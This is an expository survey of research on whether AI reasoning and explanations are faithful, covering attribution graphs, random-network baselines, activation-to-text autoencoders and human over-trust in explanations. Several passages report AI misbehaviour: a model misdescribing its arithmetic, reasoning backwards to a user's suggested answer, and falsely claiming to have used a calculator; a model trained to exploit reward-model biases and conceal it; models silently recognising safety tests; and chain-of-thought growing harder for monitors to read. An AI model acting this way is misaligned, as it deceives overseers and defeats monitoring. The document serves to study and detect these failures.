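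In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, wrote that the technique applies to only part of the model and reduces the computing power each prompt needs. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that chains-of-thought might become harder to read anyway, for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

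Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. In Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than earlier models', but warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the recurrence later.

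Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before the next token, so fewer problems require written steps. Written steps are still useful, because a model that loops a fixed number of times still has a limit on what it can do before each token. Researchers could measure the change by giving looped and ordinary models the same problems of increasing difficulty and finding where cutting the text short starts to change the answer.

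## Checking explanations against a model's internal activity

Much of a language model's computation doesn't appear in the text it writes, so researchers can check an explanation by looking for that computation in the model's activations. The probes that detected early answers were a limited check of this kind, because a probe shows whether activations carry information, not whether the model uses it. Other methods trace how one internal step leads to the next. Researchers can then change a step and see whether the answer changes.

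### Building an attribution graph

Besides attention heads, a transformer contains artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate a model's neurons using features, which are units that more often have one recognisable meaning. They call the second network a cross-layer transcoder, because a feature can contribute to the imitation of its own layer and of every later one. Training minimises

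Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty,

where the sum runs over the layers, y is the real output of a layer's neurons and ŷ is the imitation. The penalty discourages the transcoder from using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at a typical token, out of as many as 30 million. Training does not reward features for being readable. Researchers label them afterwards, by looking at the texts on which each one is most active.

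An attribution graph shows how these features led to one particular output. To draw it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with features and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce on that prompt. They also fix the attention weights at the values the model computed. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, to which an earlier feature contributes

its own activity × the weight of its link to the later feature.

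For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its link to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the "Texas" feature. The graph has a point for each feature and an arrow for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the parts that matter least to the output. This typically removes 90% of the points and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand to get a diagram they can read.

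### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities, and the graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but "Dallas" also linked directly to "Austin".

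The team then changed the activations of the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead the model to name a capital, it wrote something other than a capital. They also used a prompt about Oakland to find "California" features. When they activated these on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

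The graph predicted this answer, and the experiment could have contradicted it. Some of the other agreement between graphs and experiments is weaker evidence. When the team changes a feature, they hold earlier activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects on other features are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

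### Stated and actual arithmetic

The graphs also let researchers compare a model's account of its work with at least part of the work itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. In the graph, it reached this by two routes at once:

- One set of features made a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92.
- Another set dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

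The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the team asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

This explanation is plausible because it describes a correct way to add the numbers. It is also partly accurate, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it describes carrying a digit where the graph shows an estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanations therefore need not match how it adds, as with the models trained on crowd workers' explanations.

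An intervention on a different prompt supports the last-digit route. The prompt contained a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which the model dated to 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active here, because the date is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the date to 1998.

In the second comparison, the model used a chain-of-thought to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, after the user mentioned getting 4 as the answer by hand. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided the user's 4 by 5, the number it would multiply by in the next step, and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) Someone reading the text would see a calculation that seemed to confirm the user's answer.

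Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the team changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right answer with every suggestion the team tried. When the user suggested no answer to the cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

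A hint test could have shown that the user's suggestion changed the answer, but the graph also shows which written step the model had worked out backwards. It doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because the method takes the attention weights as given. Lindsey and colleagues knew roughly what they were looking for, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor with no prior suspicion would have found the problem.

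### A graph of a substitute model

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, with features in place of neurons, and the substitute may not work the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the substitute and the original chose the same next token, using an 18-layer model and prompts on which it was right but less than 80% confident. Without error terms, their largest substitute agreed with the model half the time. With error terms and fixed attention weights, the outputs match exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the two compute the output in the same way, as with the X-ray classifiers A and B.

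*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, points out that the interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the Dallas experiment, the team changed features that belong to the transcoder, but the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder had badly misrepresented the original model, its predictions would tend to fail.

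The method also fails often. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Readable features in untrained networks

The transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a more widely used tool trained to reconstruct each activation accurately by combining a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often find these features easy to label, but this does not show that they are the concepts the model uses.

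*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that a feature's readability alone doesn't show that a model learned to use it. It reports that Heap and colleagues found apparently readable features in transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. One likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature can pick out texts with something in common even if the network never learned to use it. In the randomization tests, some saliency maps also looked plausible when the model's parameters were random.

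The same paper describes two earlier "interpretability illusions". Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that single neurons in BERT can appear to encode a concept when they don't. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that even an intervention can mislead, because replacing part of an activation may change the output through a pathway other than the one being studied.

The California experiment could have this fault. Strongly activating "California" features might produce "Sacramento" even if the model had not been using its "Texas" features to reach "Austin". The suppression experiments complement it because they act on features that the model had activated by itself.

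### Comparing results with random networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many they made. If an analyst tests 10,000 locations where nothing is happening and accepts any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, about 500 locations will look meaningful.

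*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the error with a version of BERT whose parameters are random. Many of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe trained on them predicted this better than chance. A standard correction would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's result, which is real. The error would be to attribute the probe's accuracy to something BERT had learned.

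The proposed remedy is to run the entire analysis on many random networks as well. Let B be the number of random networks. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1).

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, p is 5 ÷ 101, or about 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them matches that score.

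Probes on every layer of the trained BERT were much better than guessing at predicting whether a review was positive, but none was reliably better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, and about 38% after layers with random weights had processed them. The probe did reliably better on the trained model's last layers than on the random ones, so the model had learned something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

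A result that doesn't beat random networks can still be true. BERT's early layers carry information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word vectors. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement, as noted in the paper, and the same was true for saliency maps.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Comparison with random networks doesn't help when several explanations fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. Two internal units, here called M and N, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

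One common way to test an explanation is to keep the units it names, set the others to zero and check whether the output stays the same. Here M alone passes, and so does N alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, since the two are equally simple. Forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does:

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, M forced to 1 | Input 0, N forced to 1 |
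|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: M alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation: N alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation: both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both units matches the network in every column. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which behaviour and interventions an explanation covers, report how uncertain it is, and list all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one. It exempts exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses.

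This practical advice suits attribution graphs. Summarizing the Dallas graph as "The model goes through Texas" would be too simple, because the graph also contained the direct link to Austin.

### Translating activations into English

Labelling features and tracing graphs takes a lot of work for each prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces readable sentences directly. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

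L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the description, R(z) is the rebuilt activation and E is an average over many examples. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error.

To report how well this works, the team compares L with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

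variance recovered = 1 − L ÷ E‖h − h̄‖².

If the average guess has an error of 1 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.3, the result is 0.7. For three Claude models, the result was between 0.6 and 0.8.

The objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, they became garbled while the score rose. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to depend on a private code.

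However, the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check the resulting hypotheses by other means.

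They used a rhyming couplet to test whether the descriptions have anything to do with what the model does. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two rebuilt activations and added it to the model's own activation at that point:

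new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that changing the description can predictably change the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, because an activation related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more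 often than after a random change.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second adds nothing to the score. Replacing the second part with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only insofar as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

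Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the score does respond to truth. They found that deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how close a statement is to the topic. All the deleted statements made claims about the text, and none described what the model was doing with it. The share of false statements also didn't fall during training, though it should have if the score had strongly rewarded truth.

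The objection is convincing about the reconstruction score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on it in their case studies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions indicated that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for and find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, a calculator was rigged to return 492, but the model ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

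The reward experiment is a more direct test of a description of what an activation does, because changing the description changed the model's choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the activation as the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that it might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and that either would respond to the same change.

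Such checks are hardest when a model may be hiding something. The method can be used to check whether a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the model's internal activity at 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 real tests, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share of responses flagged or left it unchanged.

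Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would give the same results. This is a fair criticism of both comparisons, but it applies less well to a third check. The team obtained activations by comparing a prompt that stated the model was being tested with a control prompt. Adding these activations raised the rate, and subtracting them lowered it. But adding activations about testing might lead the verbalizer to write about testing regardless of what the model would otherwise have represented.

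If the descriptions don't mention a test, that is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. In a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own text did.

The method did find a hidden aim that the researchers already knew about. They tested it on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal this. AI agents with access to the descriptions could identify the aim without seeing any training data. But descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general aim. An auditor of a commercial model would not know which layer to choose and would have no known aim to check the findings against.

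Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains its role, and testing a sample of the explanations by intervention. Researchers could run these tests with the editing method from the rabbit experiment. If changing the explanation leaves the rebuilt activation the same, the score does not support the explanation, and the report should mark it as unverified. If the activation changes, researchers can add the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

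These distinctions matter because the output is easy to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, says it turns "Claude's thoughts into text", a much stronger claim than the technical paper's, which presents it as a way to generate hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could mistake a description for testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

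### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better.

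One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that an observer can learn less from it about the model's behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

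## Why readers believe plausible explanations

Most people who read a model's reasoning cannot trace its activations or rerun the model with part of the input changed. They have only the question, the answer and the explanation, so they ask whether the explanation makes sense and whether they would have given the same reasons. These checks can catch a false statement or a bad argument, but they compare the explanation with the reader's own knowledge, so they cannot show whether it describes how the model reached its answer. People make the same mistake when they see a heat map over an opacity in a medical image and infer that the model relied on the opacity.

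Readers may also look less closely when they agree with the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral situation each, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and a chain-of-thought supporting it. In some of the chains-of-thought, the team had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

| Chain-of-thought | Readers who reported an error | Average trust in the system (1–7) |
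|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People's trust in the system closely followed their agreement with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82), and those who agreed more reported fewer errors. A correlation doesn't show which caused which. Readers did pay some attention to the text, since their trust fell when it contained errors, but only 39.4% reported an error when steps were missing. Some of them were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported an error in texts that had none. Unfaithful explanations often fail by leaving something out, as when a chain-of-thought doesn't mention the cue that changed the answer. A confident tone, with words such as "definitely", lowered the odds that readers reported an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, but didn't change their trust.

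### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Data scientists should be harder to mislead, because they build models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Some had charts from SHAP, and others had charts of a GAM, a type of model that is easier to read because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

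The team had built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Only four participants questioned the spike, and the average participant identified 2.5 of the six problems. One participant who saw the spike commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was accurate, but the participant treated it as a reason to accept the model's odd behaviour instead of investigating it.

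Kaur and colleagues then tested inaccurate charts in a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable and gave the model similar ratings for readiness to use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as ready. One person who saw the rearranged charts wrote that the top features, which included a college education and a civilian spouse, made "actual sense" as signs of a high income.

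The scrambled charts did make participants less confident in the model itself, so many of them must have sensed a problem. Those with more machine learning experience also gave lower ratings for readiness. Most people who gave high ratings relied more on intuition and past experience than on the charts, and in the earlier sessions some trusted the tools because they were popular, so the explanations were only one cause of the overconfidence. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant.

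### Guessing which sentence mattered

A chain-of-thought is easier to read than a SHAP chart, and it seems to show how each step leads to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They used reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence and had the model regenerate the later one, always taking the most probable token to avoid random variation. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they counted the original as dependent on the deleted one.

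Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. For each question, they chose from four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had this effect, and saw the start of the replacement sentence as a hint. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They did better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions.

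One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. After reaching the correct total of $64, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, is that right?" When choosing which earlier sentence this question depended on, participants most often picked the one that calculates the discounted price, $3. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went on to state the total instead of questioning it.

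"Okay, let's see" gives no reason to doubt a calculation. Deleting it may only have changed which of two almost equally likely continuations the model produced. Deleting the $3 calculation may have had no effect because the next sentence repeats the price. The low scores therefore show that people can't predict what a deletion will do, but not necessarily that they misunderstand the model's reasoning. The scores are still evidence against claims to know, from reading alone, how a model used its text.

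### Accepting wrong answers

Most users read an explanation to decide whether to accept an answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI assistant. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong. The team varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and recorded how often participants agreed with it:

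| Assistant's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When the assistant cited no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with its wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points. That agreement was already high because the study used questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. The result would have been worse if the assistant had been wrong more often.

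Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. But the result suggests that people notice some errors and that a more polished explanation of a wrong answer would be harder to reject.

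### Rewarding text for how it reads

Developers can make this worse through training. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and that developers often train language models on human preferences. This probably helps explain why models give explanations without being asked.

People and reward models rate the text of a response without seeing the computation behind it. If two models write the same argument for answer B, they get the same rating, even if one chose B because of a professor's opinion and the other because it had the relevant facts. Mentioning the professor may even lower the rating, as Chua and Evans's comparison suggested. Over many examples, such ratings train models to write acceptable reasons regardless of what led to the answer.

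*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that penalising suspicious reasoning text can remove the signs of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. Training models directly to give faithful explanations has only partly worked. When Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies, the models often went back to plausible but unfaithful explanations on complex problems.

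### How often researchers make the mistake

Barez and colleagues also estimated how many researchers treat a chain-of-thought as a faithful account of a model's computation. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers of at least eight pages with a term such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract, dated from April 2024 to June 2025. GPT-4o read extracts from each and sorted the papers into five levels:

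- **Level 0:** The paper makes no claim that chain-of-thought explains the model.
- **Level 1:** It makes the claim only in passing, for instance to introduce the topic.
- **Level 2:** It presents the text to people as an explanation, but its results don't depend on this (15.2% of papers).
- **Level 3:** Its method depends on the text reflecting the computation (18.6%).
- **Level 4:** An argument about safety or deployment depends on it (3.1%).

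The top two levels contain 21.7% of the papers. The July 2025 version, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), reported about 25%. These levels include 14 of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems, and 3 of the 13 on law and finance.

These groups are small. If the 35 medical papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around their 40% would run from about 26% to 56%. Errors in GPT-4o's labels are a bigger concern. A person sorted 100 of the 1,000 papers without seeing those labels, and the two were within one level of each other on 80. But GPT-4o had put ten papers in the top two levels that the person placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o put about 22 papers in those levels, so the person disagreed on nearly half of them. The true share could be well below 21.7%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged there. The period also ends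 in mid-2025, so the count is weak evidence about current practice, although the monthly share showed no decline up to then.

### What a faithful chain-of-thought requires

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain-of-thought:

- **Causal relevance:** The steps affect the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** The answer comes from the steps and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
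- **Completeness:** The text includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal operation.
- **Soundness:** The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or the law.

A reader who has only the text can judge just the last of these conditions. For example, a model might correctly work out that a right-angled triangle has sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, then give the perimeter as 32 cm because the prompt contains that wrong total. A reader could spot the error, since the sides add up to 30 cm. But if the prompt gave the correct total and the model copied it, the text would look perfect and still fail the second condition.

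Soundness is also an odd condition for faithfulness, because an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly and say soundness isn't a strict requirement, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first three fit the usual meaning of faithfulness better, although Zaman and Srivastava would treat completeness as separate from faithfulness.

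### People misreport their reasons too

One objection to requiring faithful explanations from AI is that people couldn't meet this standard either. The best-known evidence is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, and that this is why outside observers tend to suggest the same reasons.

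Critics thought this went too far. Smith and Miller (1978) argued that psychologists should ask when people can report their mental processes accurately, not whether they can. They also noted that participants who see only one version of an experiment can hardly know the effect of a difference between versions. Ericsson and Simon (1980) found verbal reports more reliable when people say what they are attending to as they work than when they explain themselves afterwards. A chain-of-thought resembles thinking aloud more than it resembles the shoppers' explanations, but it can still be unreliable because models often leave out cues that influenced their answers.

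Barez and colleagues accept that people misreport their reasons but give three grounds for holding models to a higher standard. The first is that in critical fields other people can check a person's account against documents and professional licences, while developers often use chain-of-thought without such checks. This is a good argument for checking models, but it doesn't show that checking them is harder than checking people. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times with small changes to the prompt, which they can't do with a doctor.

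The second reason is that training can teach a model to hide its aims. People don't normally learn to separate what they think from what they say, though they do learn to give acceptable reasons in settings such as job interviews. Developers, however, can reward millions of pieces of text for how they read, which could weaken any connection between the text and the model's computation. This is the strongest of the three reasons, but how strong it is depends on how the particular model was trained.

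Inspecting people's thoughts would raise legal and moral problems, while developers are free to inspect a model's activations. That makes a higher standard for models' explanations more achievable in principle. In practice the tools are limited, since even attribution graphs give little insight into how a model processes most prompts.

### Using an unfaithful explanation to check an answer

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient's symptoms, whether or not the model used it.

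*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support for this. In the study, people saw an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers. Explanations may have helped more here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment because LSAT questions test reasoning, so readers can check the argument against the question, which they can't do with an obscure fact they don't know.

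Results for harder problems are less clear. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged 53.8% of them correctly. Those who also saw the chain-of-thought judged 60.4% correctly, as did those who saw arguments for and against each answer. Palod and colleagues call chains-of-thought persuasive but not informative, because they made people accept more answers overall. The accuracy figures don't clearly support "not informative", but each group had only 25 people judging eight answers apiece, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

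An explanation can also help someone check one answer without showing whether to trust the model on the next one. If classifier A's explanation points to an opacity, a radiologist can look at that spot and confirm that the patient may have pneumonia. But the radiologist can't tell from the explanation that A would score a healthy patient's X-ray at 0.9 if the image had the hospital's tag on it.

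## What faithfulness tests can and cannot show

Predicting how a model will treat the next case usually requires testing its explanations, not just reading them. Most of the tests described so far are of six kinds. Each changes something and checks whether the result is what we would expect if the explanation were faithful.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What a fail shows | What a pass shows | Chief confound |
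|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | The model's parameters or training labels | The explanation would look the same if the model had learned nothing | The explanation depends on the model in some way | The choice of similarity measure |
| Removal | The parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest | Those parts mattered less than their ranks imply | The output depends on those parts | Damaged inputs look unlike the training data |
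| Word insertion | The input, by adding words | The explanation omits words that changed the answer | The explanation mentions them | An explanation that mentions everything passes |
| Hint | The prompt, by adding a cue | The text omits a cue that changed the answer | The text mentions that cue | Judges differ on what counts as a mention |
| Text editing | The written steps | The answer didn't depend on the edited words | The answer depends on the text | The model may repair the damage |
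| Internal intervention | Activations or parameters | The named part lacks the predicted effect | The change has the predicted effect | The change may act through another pathway |

### Why a fail counts for more than a pass

An unfaithful explanation can pass a test that doesn't check for its particular flaw. Suppose a reader initially gives an explanation a 50% chance of being faithful, and that 95% of faithful explanations pass the test but so do 60% of unfaithful ones. Failing the test then lowers the probability that the explanation is faithful to 11%, while passing raises it only to 61%.

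The confounds in the last column make a fail weaker evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. If they cause 30% of faithful explanations to fail as well, a fail lowers the probability of faithfulness only to 43%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a cue makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, so a fail in the hint test may also show only incompleteness.

Passing several tests adds little evidence of faithfulness if they all miss the same failures. Word insertion and the hint test both check only whether the model mentions something the experimenter added. A model could pass both and still never mention what influences its answers to ordinary questions.

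### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests of written explanations measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but the word-insertion, hint and text-editing tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could compute its answers with one set of parameters and its explanations with another, and the two could still agree. They therefore call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

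Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying, but its attribution graph shows a different method that uses two routes. Both methods give 95, so comparing the model's answers with its explanation would reveal no conflict.

The argument is less convincing for claims about which inputs mattered. If deleting the hospital tag lowers a classifier's score from 1.0 to 0.1, the tag mattered, however the classifier computed the score. Even calling consistency "necessary" for faithfulness needs a qualification. A model may detect a dog when answering one question and miss it when answering another, so its two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful.

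Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2-7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% in the hint test to 65% in the word-insertion test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% in the tests that add a hint or reword its reasoning, and 0% in the tests that cut the reasoning short, put a mistake in it or replace it with dots. The edits had little effect on GPT-2, which counts as faithful in the first two tests and unfaithful in the other three.

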